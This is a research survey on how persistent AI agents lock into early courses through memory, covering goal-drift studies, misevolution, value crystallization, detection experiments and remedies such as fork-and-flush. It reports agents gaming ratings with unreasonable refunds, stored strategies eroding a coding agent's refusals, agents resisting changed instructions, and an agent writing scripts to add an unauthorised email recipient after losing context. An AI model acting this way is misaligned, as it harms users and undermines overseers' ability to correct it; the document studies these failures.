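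Companions often fail to provide this continuity. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit called ANCHOR, which tested whether companions kept a consistent character across 2,008 conversations with 27 personas. The companions correctly recalled the course of the relationship 44.4% of the time, and their recall of the user's state was close to chance under all three memory setups. Poor recall removes much of what users rely on, though it doesn't prove that a companion's character changed.

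Behnam and colleagues' data show why continuity is hard. They released ten real people's conversations with a companion, 27,218 messages in total. Only 3.4% of the people's messages depended on something from earlier, but the earlier message was typically more than 2,000 messages back.

Companions can also hold on to outdated beliefs about the user. Behnam and colleagues cite another benchmark, HorizonBench, in which a user's preferences change over time. All 25 models tested on it tended to pick the preference from before the change. A good companion therefore has to keep its character while updating its beliefs about the user, and making its history more or less influential overall wouldn't achieve both.

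The same mechanism can produce both lock-in and a stable character. The 2026 study *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* tested persistent agents whose software sometimes dropped the text describing their persona. It found no failures in 20 sessions where that text was present on every turn, and none in 20 sessions that resumed without it after a conversation rich in the persona. The agent's history had kept the character going, much as a history full of ants might keep the ant agent on the topic of ants.

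### Agents that are too easily moved

Experiments on goal drift show agents abandoning a course they should have kept. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed the agents towards the other goal, without telling them to change.

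The main drift score compares runs with and without this pressure:

drift = share of budget invested according to the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Instructions that told the agent to ignore everything except the goal greatly reduced the drift.

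In a second experiment, agents were too slow to change. They were told to pursue profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to the emissions goal. The longer they had pursued profits, the worse they were at returning to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but after the longest profit phase, and under pressure, it kept many shares it should have sold.

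When Arike and colleagues cleared the agents' context but left their investments in place, a longer profit phase no longer made the drift worse. This suggests that the agents had been continuing the pattern in their own records. The researchers use "goal drift" both for agents that give in to emails and for agents that keep buying for profit after the profit phase ends. However, an agent that gives in to emails needs to stick to its current goal more firmly, while one that keeps buying for profit needs to give up its earlier goal.

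Newer models are much better at resisting pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. In another of the paper's tests, an agent pursued profits for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

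The researchers made this change without announcing it, so some agents may not have noticed. The starting goal was also assigned rather than arising by chance during the run. Even so, the test shows that a record of past actions can outweigh current instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that agents which resist drift may also resist correction, so sticking to a goal is only desirable if the goal is right and people can still change it.

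### When one incident becomes a rule

Narrowing is most concerning when an agent turns a lucky result into a habit. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that become less safe from learning from their own activity in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call this misevolution.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B made ordinary software repairs and stored the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the repairs and 54.4% with the stored strategies in its context, although its weights had not changed.

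In another experiment, researchers gave seven models invented records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and the feedback each action had received. They then presented a new case in which the action that had worked before would harm the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Several leading models repeated the previously successful action in more than 60% of cases, while none of the models acted unsafely without the records. This is good evidence that the records caused the behaviour, but the researchers wrote them to be misleading, so the figure doesn't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

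Shao and colleagues also followed a customer service agent for 100 simulated rounds, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had given a refund for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

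The change was abrupt, so an operator who checked the agent at round 50 would have had no warning. It also came halfway through the run, which means an agent can lock in on an incident at any time, and early incidents matter more only because they have longer to take effect. But this was a single run, and nobody removed the refund from the agent's memory to see whether its behavior would recover.

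Telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions helped only partly. The average rate of unsafe choices in the misleading cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

### Could memory change an agent's values?

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, extends this concern from habits to values. The essay argues as follows:

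1. Companies will give agents lasting memory because an assistant that can't learn on the job is of limited use.
2. Such an agent will store new beliefs as well as new skills.
3. Some beliefs change what a goal means in practice. If an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, its goal of being helpful to people now covers them too.
4. An agent that keeps reflecting on its beliefs may make them more consistent, until they settle into a stable set of values. Herd calls this "value crystallization".

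The values an agent settles into could be better or worse than its original ones. Herd leaves open whether they would depend on the path the agent took or whether someone who understood the model well enough could predict them. In this report's terms, predictable values would be a default, while path-dependent ones could lock in. Herd argues that harmful learning is difficult to prevent because no clear line separates it from the learning that makes an agent useful.

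In a comment on the essay, gwern objected that ChatGPT's memory had made no big difference, and that at the time it seemed to retrieve a few past conversations and summarise the user. That was a fair point about chatbots in 2025, but it applies less well to agents that edit their own identity files. When Alisch and colleagues swapped agents' memories, the agents' behaviour changed.

Another commenter thought that memory would make most current alignment methods fail. Herd disagreed because these agents still have a language model at their core, so training that model well remains important. The studies of agents without tasks support this to some extent, since much of what those agents did came from the model rather than their history. But Shao and colleagues' coding agent had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and its stored strategies undid almost half of that training's effect.

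Herd's essay offers little direct evidence about values, and Herd calls for experiments that let agents form beliefs in text-based worlds. Personality scores, refusals and refunds are related to values but are not themselves values.

### A test for harmful narrowing

The arguments on both sides suggest a test with two conditions. An agent's narrowing is a fault if:

- the agent would choose differently on its present evidence had its early history been different, and
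- the better option is within reach at an acceptable cost.

We can apply the opening condition to the ant agent by imagining a copy whose run began with glaciers. Both agents now know the same facts about how well each kind of essay has done. Both also have the ant simulator, because a tool that saves time is a good reason to stay with ants and the comparison is only fair if they share it. If the copy chooses glaciers while the original chooses ants, the way their runs began is still determining the choice. If both choose ants, the cause is either the evidence or a default.

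The cost condition depends on how much of the run is left:

net gain = extra value per project × projects left − cost of switching

Suppose the agent writes one essay a day for 30 days. Each essay on glaciers instead of ants would be worth an extra 20 minutes of the agent's time, and switching would take five hours. With 25 essays left, switching gains 200 minutes, so staying with ants is a fault, but with ten left it loses 100 minutes, so staying is sensible. Any harm to people who rely on the agent should also count against switching, and for a companion agent that harm could easily outweigh the time involved.

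An agent that has never tried glaciers may have no evidence that they are better, so its options must include trying them to find out. If a one-hour trial has a one-in-four chance of leading to a gain of ten hours, the average gain is an hour and a half after subtracting the hour spent. An agent that never runs such trials because of one bad day early on has narrowed harmfully, even though it has no evidence in favour of glaciers.

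*A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) proposes a simpler check for simulated characters. A character passes if new evidence changes its later state, and fails if it ignores the evidence, keeps putting it off or absorbs it "into the old shell". This check would catch many stuck agents, but it could also fail an agent that had good reason not to change course because the new evidence, though real, was too weak.

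The customer service agent probably fails the two-part test. It seems to have changed its behavior because of one rewarded refund, and it would have lost little by refusing unreasonable requests. Szeider's o3 agent that worked on ant colonies probably passes, since nothing suggests that another subject would have been better.

The agents that Lim and colleagues studied are harder to judge. Some did better when told to switch strategy partway through, so a better strategy was available to them. But if their first strategy was the model's default, a different early history would not have helped, and the fault is in the model.

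Narrowing is also harder to judge when an agent has no assigned task, because there is no set standard for "better". The ant agent's operator might care about the quality of its essays, their variety or how many people read them, and thirty days of essays about ants could be a success by one of these measures and a failure by another.

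## How could lock-in be detected?

A researcher has to compare runs to detect lock-in, because a single run that narrows looks much the same whatever the cause. The ant agent might spend thirty days on ants because its model favours ants in every run, because its instructions or library point towards insects, or because its first essay led it to keep writing about them. Watching the same agent for another month would do little to show which explanation is right.

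Economists face this problem when they study unemployment. If people who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year, unemployment may have made them harder to employ, or a lasting difference such as poor health may explain both years. If nobody has measured that difference, past unemployment will wrongly look like a cause. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) calls this spurious state dependence. A model's default, like poor health, is a lasting difference that can produce this error.

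Pooling runs from different models can make earlier choices appear to influence later ones when they don't. Suppose one model picks ants for 90% of its projects and another for 10%, and neither is affected by its past. In their combined records, the next project is about ants 82% of the time after an ant project and 18% of the time after any other. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (2026), a study of how things spread through populations, found that averaging over unlike groups can make strong self-reinforcement (g above 1 in the urn models) appear even when no group has it. Researchers should therefore analyse each model separately.

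Even that may not be enough if they only observe. Compare a Pólya urn that starts with one red and one black ball with a coin whose bias someone picked at random, anywhere from 0 to 1, before the first toss. Every sequence of reds and blacks is exactly as likely from the coin as from the urn. For red, red, black, the probability is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

in both cases. Yet the urn's first draw influences every later one, while the coin's first toss influences nothing. To tell them apart, someone has to interfere. If an experimenter adds a red ball by hand, the chance that the next draw is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the experimenter places the coin red side up and calls that the first toss, the chance for the next toss is still 1/2.

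### Repeating the same start

A researcher can first look for a default by starting many copies of an agent from identical files. If 30 out of 30 copies choose ants, a default is likely, because a model that chose something else in one run out of ten would produce that result only about 4% of the time.

If the copies scatter instead, researchers need a baseline, because some scatter would occur even if history had no influence. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, built one into their experiment, which adapted a well-known study of how people choose unfamiliar songs. Each agent had an invented persona, saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate worlds:

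- In one world, 1,440 agents saw nothing of one another's recommendations.
- In eight worlds, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had so far.
- In another eight, 720 agents saw those counts and a list sorted by them.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds of the same kind. For the baseline, they repeatedly split the independent world into random halves and compared the halves. For every model, the baseline was close to zero and unpredictability was higher when agents could see the counts. Worlds of the same kind differed only by chance at the start, so this is strong evidence that the history of recommendations made them diverge. Unpredictability was about half as high for models that reasoned before answering as for those that didn't.

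Hashemi and colleagues also tested how much the earliest choices mattered. They correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in that world. They then compared this with how well the independent world, which reflects the songs' own appeal, matched the songs' final shares. These are the correlations for the worlds with sorted lists:

| Population | First 30 and later choices | Independent world and final shares |
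|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.72 | 0.56 |

When people saw the counts without a sorted list, the first 30 people were a much worse guide (0.32) than the songs' own appeal (0.74). For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents were still a better guide than the songs' appeal. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to different songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked.

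The correlations don't prove that the first 30 agents' choices caused what followed, since those choices partly reflect tastes that all the agents share. Testing for causation would have required giving randomly chosen songs an early lead. The study also doesn't show whether a single agent gets locked in by its own earlier choices, because each agent acted only once, adding to a record it shared with others.

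### Assigning the first choice at random

Random assignment removes the common causes that make observed runs hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher starts 40 copies of one agent, randomly picks 20 to begin with a project on theme A, and has the others begin with theme B. The researcher leaves that first project out of the count. Theme A takes 70% of later activity in the runs that began with A and 40% in those that began with B, so the estimated effect of the first choice is

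70% − 40% = 30 percentage points

A takes 70% when the agent begins with A and 40% when it begins with B, so the model or the task accounts for much of A's share. Someone who had only the runs that began with A couldn't separate this from the effect of starting with A.

The estimate is uncertain because runs in the same group will differ. If theme A's share has a standard deviation of 25 points between such runs, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 14 to 46 points. With three runs per group, a common number in this research, the interval would be −27 to 87 points, and we would learn almost nothing about the effect. These calculations treat each run as one observation, however many projects it contains, because projects within a run influence one another.

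How the researcher assigns the choice also matters. An agent ordered to write about ants may stay with ants because the order is still in its context. Similarly, Lim and colleagues' agent may have kept to its plan because a human reviewer had approved it. A cleaner method is to let some copies choose freely, save an ant essay and a glacier essay that they wrote, and insert one of the two into each new run as the agent's own first piece of work.

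If all copies start from exactly the same text, their free first choices are already close to random, since little besides chance in the model's sampling separates them. The researcher could then compare the runs that happened to begin with ants with those that happened to begin with glaciers. But if the model begins with glaciers in only one run out of twenty, it would take about 400 runs to get 20 that begin with glaciers.

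### Does the effect fade?

An average of 30 points over the whole run could hide an effect that is disappearing. The researcher should therefore calculate the gap separately for each part of the run. Both invented patterns below average 70% and 40%:

| Days after the first project | Fading: theme A's share after starting on A / on B | Gap | Lasting: theme A's share after starting on A / on B | Gap |
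|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80% / 35% | 45 | 70% / 40% | 30 |
| 11–20 | 70% / 40% | 30 | 70% / 40% | 30 |
| 21–30 | 60% / 45% | 15 | 70% / 40% | 30 |

In both cases the agent's course depends on its first project, but only the lasting pattern suggests lock-in. Even then, the result holds only for the period measured. In the habit model of Moran and colleagues, an agent can stay with one option for thousands of steps before leaving it.

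Hashemi and colleagues tested whether the effect of early choices faded in their song worlds by checking whether recommendations matched the songs' own appeal more closely in the second half of each world than in the first. With people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. With models, it improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when the lists were sorted. A longer experiment might still have found a correction.

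### Forking a run midway

Forks can show when a run's course became settled. Suppose half of all copies of an agent end up on ants, and a researcher takes one that did, forks it at three points and continues each fork 20 times. These figures are also invented:

| Point of the fork | Continuations that end up on ants |
|---|---|
| Before the first essay | 10 of 20 |
| After the first essay | 12 of 20 |
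| After day three | 19 of 20 |

Twelve is close to ten, so there is little sign that the first essay mattered. Something between the first essay and the end of day three mostly settled the course, and the researcher can place more forks in that period to find it. This method would also detect an incident late in a run, such as the refund that seems to have changed Shao and colleagues' customer service agent.

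A fork copies the agent's files and context but not the outside world. If the ant agent has emailed a biologist, only one copy can receive the reply, unless the researcher records it and gives it to all of them. A simulated environment can be copied along with the agent, but it may leave out the people and websites that shape a real agent's course.

### Replacing early memories

Suppose the 30-point effect in the 40-run example lasts. To test whether it depends on early memories, the researcher could fork every run on day ten and remove the notes from the first two days in one copy of each. If the gap between the two groups falls to 5 points in the altered copies but stays at 30 in the unaltered ones, most of the effect depends on those notes. If the gap stays at 30 in both sets of copies, the effect may have passed into later notes, files or tools, such as the ant simulator.

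Deleting notes also shortens what the agent reads, and a shorter history alone can change its behaviour. The researcher should therefore replace the notes with others of the same length. The researcher should also remove an equal amount of later notes from another set of copies, to show the effect of memory loss in general.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a replacement to separate the effect of a history's content from the effect of its length. Two or three agents running on the same model played games of up to 500 rounds in which each agent could cooperate or look after itself. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents saw. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, agents that saw more of the past cooperated less. In a two-player game of trust, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 9.5% when it saw 80.

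The models may have cooperated less because the longer text confused them or because it contained a record of past betrayals. To distinguish between these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table shows the rate of cooperation in the trust game.

| Model | Real history | Oldest 40 rounds replaced | Oldest 78 rounds replaced |
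|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% |

Replacing 78 rounds raised cooperation in all five models without changing the length of the history, so the content must have been responsible. Replacing only the older half did little in most of them, though Llama 3.3 70B's three runs varied so widely in that condition that its average means little. Forty recent rounds were apparently enough to keep cooperation low. Testing for lock-in by removing early memories may therefore mislead. If an early event has already produced many similar records, removing the original may change nothing even though it started the process.

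The choice of replacement also matters. Replacing the real history with rounds of perfect cooperation removes bad evidence and adds good evidence, so the recovery doesn't show which change helped. In another game, Liu and colleagues tried a replacement that mixed fully cooperative and fully selfish rounds. With 78 rounds replaced, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the purely cooperative history but only 3.1% after the mixed one, about the same as with its real history. Similarly, if a researcher replaces all the ant agent's notes with notes on glaciers and the agent takes up glaciers, the new notes may have drawn it there whether or not the old ones were keeping it on ants. Notes on a mixture of subjects would be a fairer test.

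Liu and colleagues argue that long memories amplify early accidents. In a game where players contribute to a shared pot, the standard deviation between Llama 4 Scout's runs was 0.2 percentage points when it saw the last two rounds and 24.0 when it saw the last 80. But there were only three runs per setting, and in the trust game the same model's runs stayed close together. Because agents saw only the most recent rounds, the opening rounds were out of view for most of each game, so the experiment didn't test the influence of a first choice. It is still a good model for testing the influence of a record.

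### Measuring breadth

All these comparisons need a way to say how narrow a run has become. One option, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, is the exponential of the entropy of the theme shares:

breadth = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of activity that goes to theme i. The result is the number of equally common themes that would give the same variety. An agent that splits its activity evenly among four themes scores 4. If one theme takes 70% and the other three take 10% each, the score is about 2.6. An agent with a single theme scores 1.

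Researchers should compare periods with the same number of projects, because having fewer projects can lower the score. For example, an agent that picks evenly among ten themes but finishes only five projects a week can't score above 5 for any week. The score also depends on how the researcher divides subjects into themes.

A falling score doesn't prove lock-in, because the score also falls if the model drifts towards its default, if the agent concentrates on finishing a large project, or if it tries several subjects fairly and finds one that suits it best. An agent can also lock in without the score falling. If its first project fixes the share for ants at 70% from the start, the score stays at 2.6. The score would stay at 2.6 even if the agent moved from 70% ants to 70% glaciers, because the formula doesn't take into account which theme has which share. The switch rate that Lim and colleagues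 used does detect such a move.

The score is more informative when researchers calculate it for each run and for all runs combined. Suppose each of 40 runs scores 2.6, with one theme taking 70%. If that theme is ants every time, the combined activity also scores 2.6, and the narrowing looks like a default. If each of four themes leads in ten of the runs, the combined activity scores 4, so runs of the same agent have narrowed in different directions. (The silhouette score that Masumori and colleagues used also measures how distinct agents have become.) Researchers can then randomize first choices or fork runs to test whether early events decided the direction.

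### Monitoring one live run

An operator with a single live agent can't rerun its first month forty times, so it would help to have a simple property of the memory store that warns of lock-in. The similarity of the notes is an obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues tested it on 805 saved memory stores from 13 memory methods, comparing when the notes became more alike with when the agent's accuracy on tasks began to fall.

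On average, the notes gave no advance warning, with a median lead of zero, and none of 13 other measures of the stores gave a reliable warning. The test could have missed a real effect, because the researchers could locate both turning points in only seven series of stores for average similarity and in at most 18 for any measure. In a looser analysis, notes moved closer to their nearest neighbours about 50 tasks before the first checkpoint after accuracy peaked. But the number of stored notes changed just as early and is much easier to measure.

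Gupta and colleagues also trained two programs on these stores to predict trouble and applied them to their long crafting runs. The programs raised false alarms in 56.9% of their decisions about memories that showed no collapse. They detected the failure of the agent that overfilled its prompt in only 18% of the decisions they made after it had failed. Extending a straight line through the first two measured sizes of that agent's memory was much simpler and worked better. The line predicted that the memory would exceed the model's input limit at task 2,055, and the memory exceeded it at about task 2,100.

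These tests concern falling accuracy, not narrowing. Similar notes may well be a sign that an agent keeps returning to one subject, but they can't show why it does so. A falling breadth score has the same limitation.

Even a fairly accurate alarm for lock-in is likely to produce false alarms if it runs every day. If it has a 5% chance of going off wrongly on any given day, and the days are independent, an operator has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days. When lock-in is rare, most of the agents flagged can be false positives. Suppose 10 of 100 agents have locked in, and an alarm catches 8 of them but also flags 18 of the other 90. More than two thirds of the 26 flagged agents have not locked in.

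An operator could still keep a few cheap records:

- the share of recent projects on each theme, and the breadth score
- the date of every note the agent retrieves, to show how often it relies on its first few days
- promising ideas that the agent wrote down and never returned to
- failed actions that the agent repeats

If these look worrying, the operator can run a small experiment without disturbing the agent. They copy its current state 40 times, replace the early notes in 20 of the copies with mixed notes of the same length, and ask every copy what it would do next. If 18 of the 20 unaltered copies propose another ant project but only 9 of the altered ones do, the early notes are influencing the agent's next choice. This takes 40 short replies, whereas the full experiment takes 40 thirty-day runs, which would cost $12,000 at $10 a day per run.

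The short test can still mislead because it measures only what an agent proposes, not what it finishes. An altered copy that proposes glaciers might return to ants once it finds the simulator among its files. If both groups propose ants equally often, the cause could be the model's default preference, the task, or later notes that repeat the early ones. The operator can narrow down the cause by replacing the later notes as well, then giving a fresh copy of the model the same instructions with no history.

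## What helps an agent leave an early course?

An agent is more likely to leave an early course if its operator clears its chat, runs several continuations from the same files and keeps the best one. On long research and engineering tasks, this method beat a single run that cost the same. But the operator needs a score to pick the best continuation, and there usually isn't one when an agent chooses its own goals.

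Other remedies change the agent's stored notes, its next goal, the moment at which it reconsiders, or the model itself.

| What the remedy changes | What the agent keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (clear recent messages) | Files and notes | Reasoning and instructions it never wrote down | Time to work out where it was |
| Stored memory (remove or replace notes) | Any other files and tools | Facts and lessons | Repeated work and mistakes |
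| Next goal (set aside time for neglected subjects) | Everything | Nothing | Time away from the main project |
| Decision to reconsider (schedule a review) | Everything | Nothing, unless it switches | The review, plus any needless switch |
| Training (change the model's weights) | Notes and files | Some of the model's old habits | Computing power and access to the weights |

### Several fresh starts from the same files

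Cai and colleagues call their method fork-and-flush. They developed it after seeing eight identical runs on one task level off at very different scores. A score doesn't show whether two programs use the same idea, so they made a map of the agents' ideas:

1. They took up to 51 evenly spaced submissions from each run.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a detailed specification, so that variable names and coding style wouldn't affect the comparison.
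3. The same model compared the specifications three at a time and judged which were most alike in approach.
4. A program placed the submissions on a flat map so that the distances agreed with as many of those judgments as possible.

Submissions from one run mostly stayed in one part of the map, and the eight runs settled in five groups. To check the map, the researchers held back a fifth of the judgments. Across five tasks, the maps predicted 85% of them correctly, against 50% for guessing and 56% for a rule that assumed submissions from the same run were more alike. A second mapping method predicted 83% and gave similar groups with less distinct boundaries.

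This is fairly good evidence that the runs pursued different ideas. A default can't explain the differences, because all the runs started from the same state with the same model. The count of five groups is less meaningful, since the clustering method divides any map into groups, even when the boundaries are unclear. One model also wrote and judged all the specifications. On a scheduling task, the groups overlapped and runs moved freely between them, so not every task traps agents like this.

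Fork-and-flush works as follows:

1. Four agents start with empty workspaces, and each spends about 6% of the total budget. The one with the highest score becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until the run has used 33% of the budget.
3. The software makes four copies of the leader's files and starts an agent with an empty chat on each. Each again spends about 6% of the budget.
4. The copy with the highest score becomes the new leader, and the software discards the others.
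5. The new leader works alone until 66% of the budget, when the software repeats steps 3 and 4. The last leader then uses what remains.

Over the three rounds, the software discards nine branches, which use about 54% of the budget, so the line of work it keeps gets less than half the computation of an ordinary run.

It still did better. Over 13 tasks, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, a single run 0.47 and the best of four separate runs 0.54, all on the same budget. Its average was the highest of the three on 12 tasks. The researchers also tested each half of the method on 11 of the tasks:

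| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 |
| Clear the chat, one branch | 0.55 |
| Four branches, keep the chat | 0.57 |
| Clear the chat, four branches | 0.71 |

If the separate gains from branching and clearing the chat simply added up, the full method would score 0.67, so most of its advantage seems to be the sum of those two gains. Branching alone raised the average on ten of the 11 tasks, while clearing alone raised it on six and lowered it on five. On one contest problem, clearing alone raised the average from 123.5 to 160.8, well above the full method's 129.7. The effects of clearing seem to be hard to predict, and branching lets the operator try it four times and keep the best result.

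The gains were uneven across tasks, which the averages don't show. The researchers rescaled each task's scores so that its worst run counted as 0 and its best as 1, so a task where the average rose from 72.59 to 72.81 counts as much as one where it doubled from 24.6 to 49.5. They also set each task's budget at about the point where single runs levelled off. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can get past a plateau, but it probably exaggerates the benefit for an agent that is still improving on its own.

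Branching helps only if the branches turn out differently. In a separate test on logic puzzles of varying size, three small models' scores varied most from run to run when they were about halfway between random guessing and a strong solver's result. On puzzles that were very easy or far too hard, every run scored much the same. Some of this is unavoidable, because scores near the top or bottom of a scale have little room to vary. Still, the result suggests that branching wastes money on tasks the agent always solves or always fails.

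### The task on which a single run won

Fork-and-flush did worse than single runs on a code-breaking task with 200 puzzles from ten families of increasing difficulty. It solved 144.6 puzzles on average, while single runs solved 155.3. Cai and colleagues don't explain why it did worse.

Clearing alone (148.4) and branching alone (147.0) also did worse than a single run, and the best of four separate runs did worst of all (141.1). Every way of breaking up the work lowered the score, which suggests that continuity helps on this task. One possible reason is that progress adds up across the puzzle families. If one branch breaks the fourth family and another breaks the fifth, the software keeps only one branch, which then has to redo the other's work. Part of the gap may be luck, since there were only five fork-and-flush runs and their scores varied widely.

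An operator could reduce this loss by letting the new leader read what the discarded branches found. In the published method the branches don't share anything.

### Files can carry the old idea forward

The agents' software already condensed their chats into summaries from time to time, but the agents still stayed in their groups. Even an empty chat often isn't enough to make them leave. In one run on a task about packing shapes into a rectangle, the software started four branches with empty chats. Three stayed within one typical step of where they began on the map. The fourth moved 43 typical steps in its first submission (ten on the alternative map), and the run ended at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the typical single run.

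The three that stayed had no old messages to imitate, but they still had the old program. Adjusting a working program is usually easier than writing a new one, and a newcomer can see from the files what the previous agent thought worth doing. The ant agent's persona file and simulator could likewise lead it back to ants.

The operator could also remove those files, though this would slow the agent down at first. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave five agents series of related research tasks, and compared runs that kept their accumulated state with runs that started afresh on each task. A quarter of the way to the deadline, the runs that kept their state led by an average of 24.0 points. At the deadline they led by 1.2, and only two of the five agents still scored higher when they kept their state. On these tasks, starting afresh mostly delayed progress. That delay might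 matter little to an agent with a week left, but an agent with only an hour would not have time to catch up.

Whether a reset helps also depends on how good the accumulated work is. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the working environment of data-analysis agents once, partway through a task. This helped on tasks where the agents had been doing badly and hurt where they had been doing well. The pattern is plausible, but chance would produce some of it, because the paper sorted the tasks by how well the uninterrupted runs had done, and a run that follows an unusually bad one tends to be better with or without a reset.

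Clearing an agent's context can also remove information it needs to behave properly. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI incident report about an agent that lost its context during a task. The agent then pursued an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, though it never ran them. Zava recommends that the software reload the task and its permissions before the agent uses any tool again.

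### When should an agent reconsider?

A fixed schedule makes an agent reconsider its course even when nobody has recognised that it is stuck. Cai and colleagues first tried triggering a review when progress stopped, but in 15 of 25 runs the trigger never fired before the budget ran out. Tiny improvements kept resetting the trigger, so an agent making slow progress with a poor idea never counted as stuck. The exact schedule may not matter much. On six tasks, reconsidering once at the halfway point and reconsidering twice, at 33% and 66%, both beat single runs, although some of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

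Just telling the agent to try something else, which would be simpler, had no detectable effect. In each later round of fork-and-flush, two of the four branches were told to pick a different approach and not to tune the existing one, even if the results got worse at first. Those branches won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, which is within chance variation of the 50% expected if the instruction made no difference.

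This fits the forks that Lim and colleagues ran, where a general request to reconsider changed only details but an order to adopt a named alternative worked. An operator can give that order only if they know a good alternative. However, the 46% figure measures only how often the instructed branches won, and those branches may well have tried more varied ideas that happened to score no better.

An agent might also learn when to start over. *Traverse* (2026) trains web-search agents to manage their own context, first on examples from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning. Each reset splits a run into separate pieces of text, which makes it hard to tell which piece deserves credit for the result. During reinforcement learning, *Traverse* trains only on the last piece. This is simple, but a decision to reset in an earlier piece would get no direct feedback from that stage.

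### Training an agent to vary its strategy

Reinforcement learning also tends to entrench early habits. A model earns no reward on tasks it never completes, so training mostly strengthens what it could already do.

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, tried to get round this by making models vary their plans as well as their actions. The method changes ordinary training in three ways:

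- Before each action, the model writes a short strategy that describes what it intends to do.
- The software samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, so that plans vary a lot but the model still carries them out carefully.
- In some attempts, the model sees a strategy that failed earlier on the same task, criticises it and writes a new one. In others it sees one that succeeded and writes a variation.

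In one phone task, the agent had to open a menu and change the file type to save a note as a text file. With ordinary sampling, the model tapped slightly different spots on the file name 16 times, but with varied strategies it tapped several parts of the screen, including the menu.

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar tasks the models completed.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
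|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone apps | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Tidying a simulated home | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Using tools across several apps | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The comparison models also wrote a strategy before each action, so the gain came from varying the strategies, not just from stating them. Training also let the model solve problems it had not solved before. Before training, it solved 69% of one set of programming problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After Strategy-Guided Exploration, it solved 73% on a typical single attempt. The failed strategies were more useful than the successful ones.

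Szot and colleagues didn't test lock-in. Their tasks took tens of steps, and the agents saw earlier strategies only during training. The method seems to widen the range of things a model tries from a fresh start. That would help an agent like Lim and colleagues', which began most runs with much the same strategy. It might do less for the ant agent after thirty days, when its context and notes could hold hundreds of its own strategies about ants. The method also needs a capable model (one with 600 million parameters barely benefited) and slows down the agent, which has to write a strategy at every step.

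### Training without resets

Most training resets the agent before each task, so it never practises working with what it left behind in earlier tasks. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a study by Romain Froger and colleagues that turned two standard sets of agent tasks into unbroken sequences. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable when their conversation, files and past errors carried over. Froger and colleagues then trained agents on whole sequences, which made them more reliable, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on.

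*CRONOS* (2026) found something similar with robots that had to do four tasks in a row. One model completed the second task 40% of the time after training in which each task continued from the last, compared with 26% after training on separate attempts. Results on the first task were about the same, so the benefit appeared only when the robot had to continue from what it had already done.

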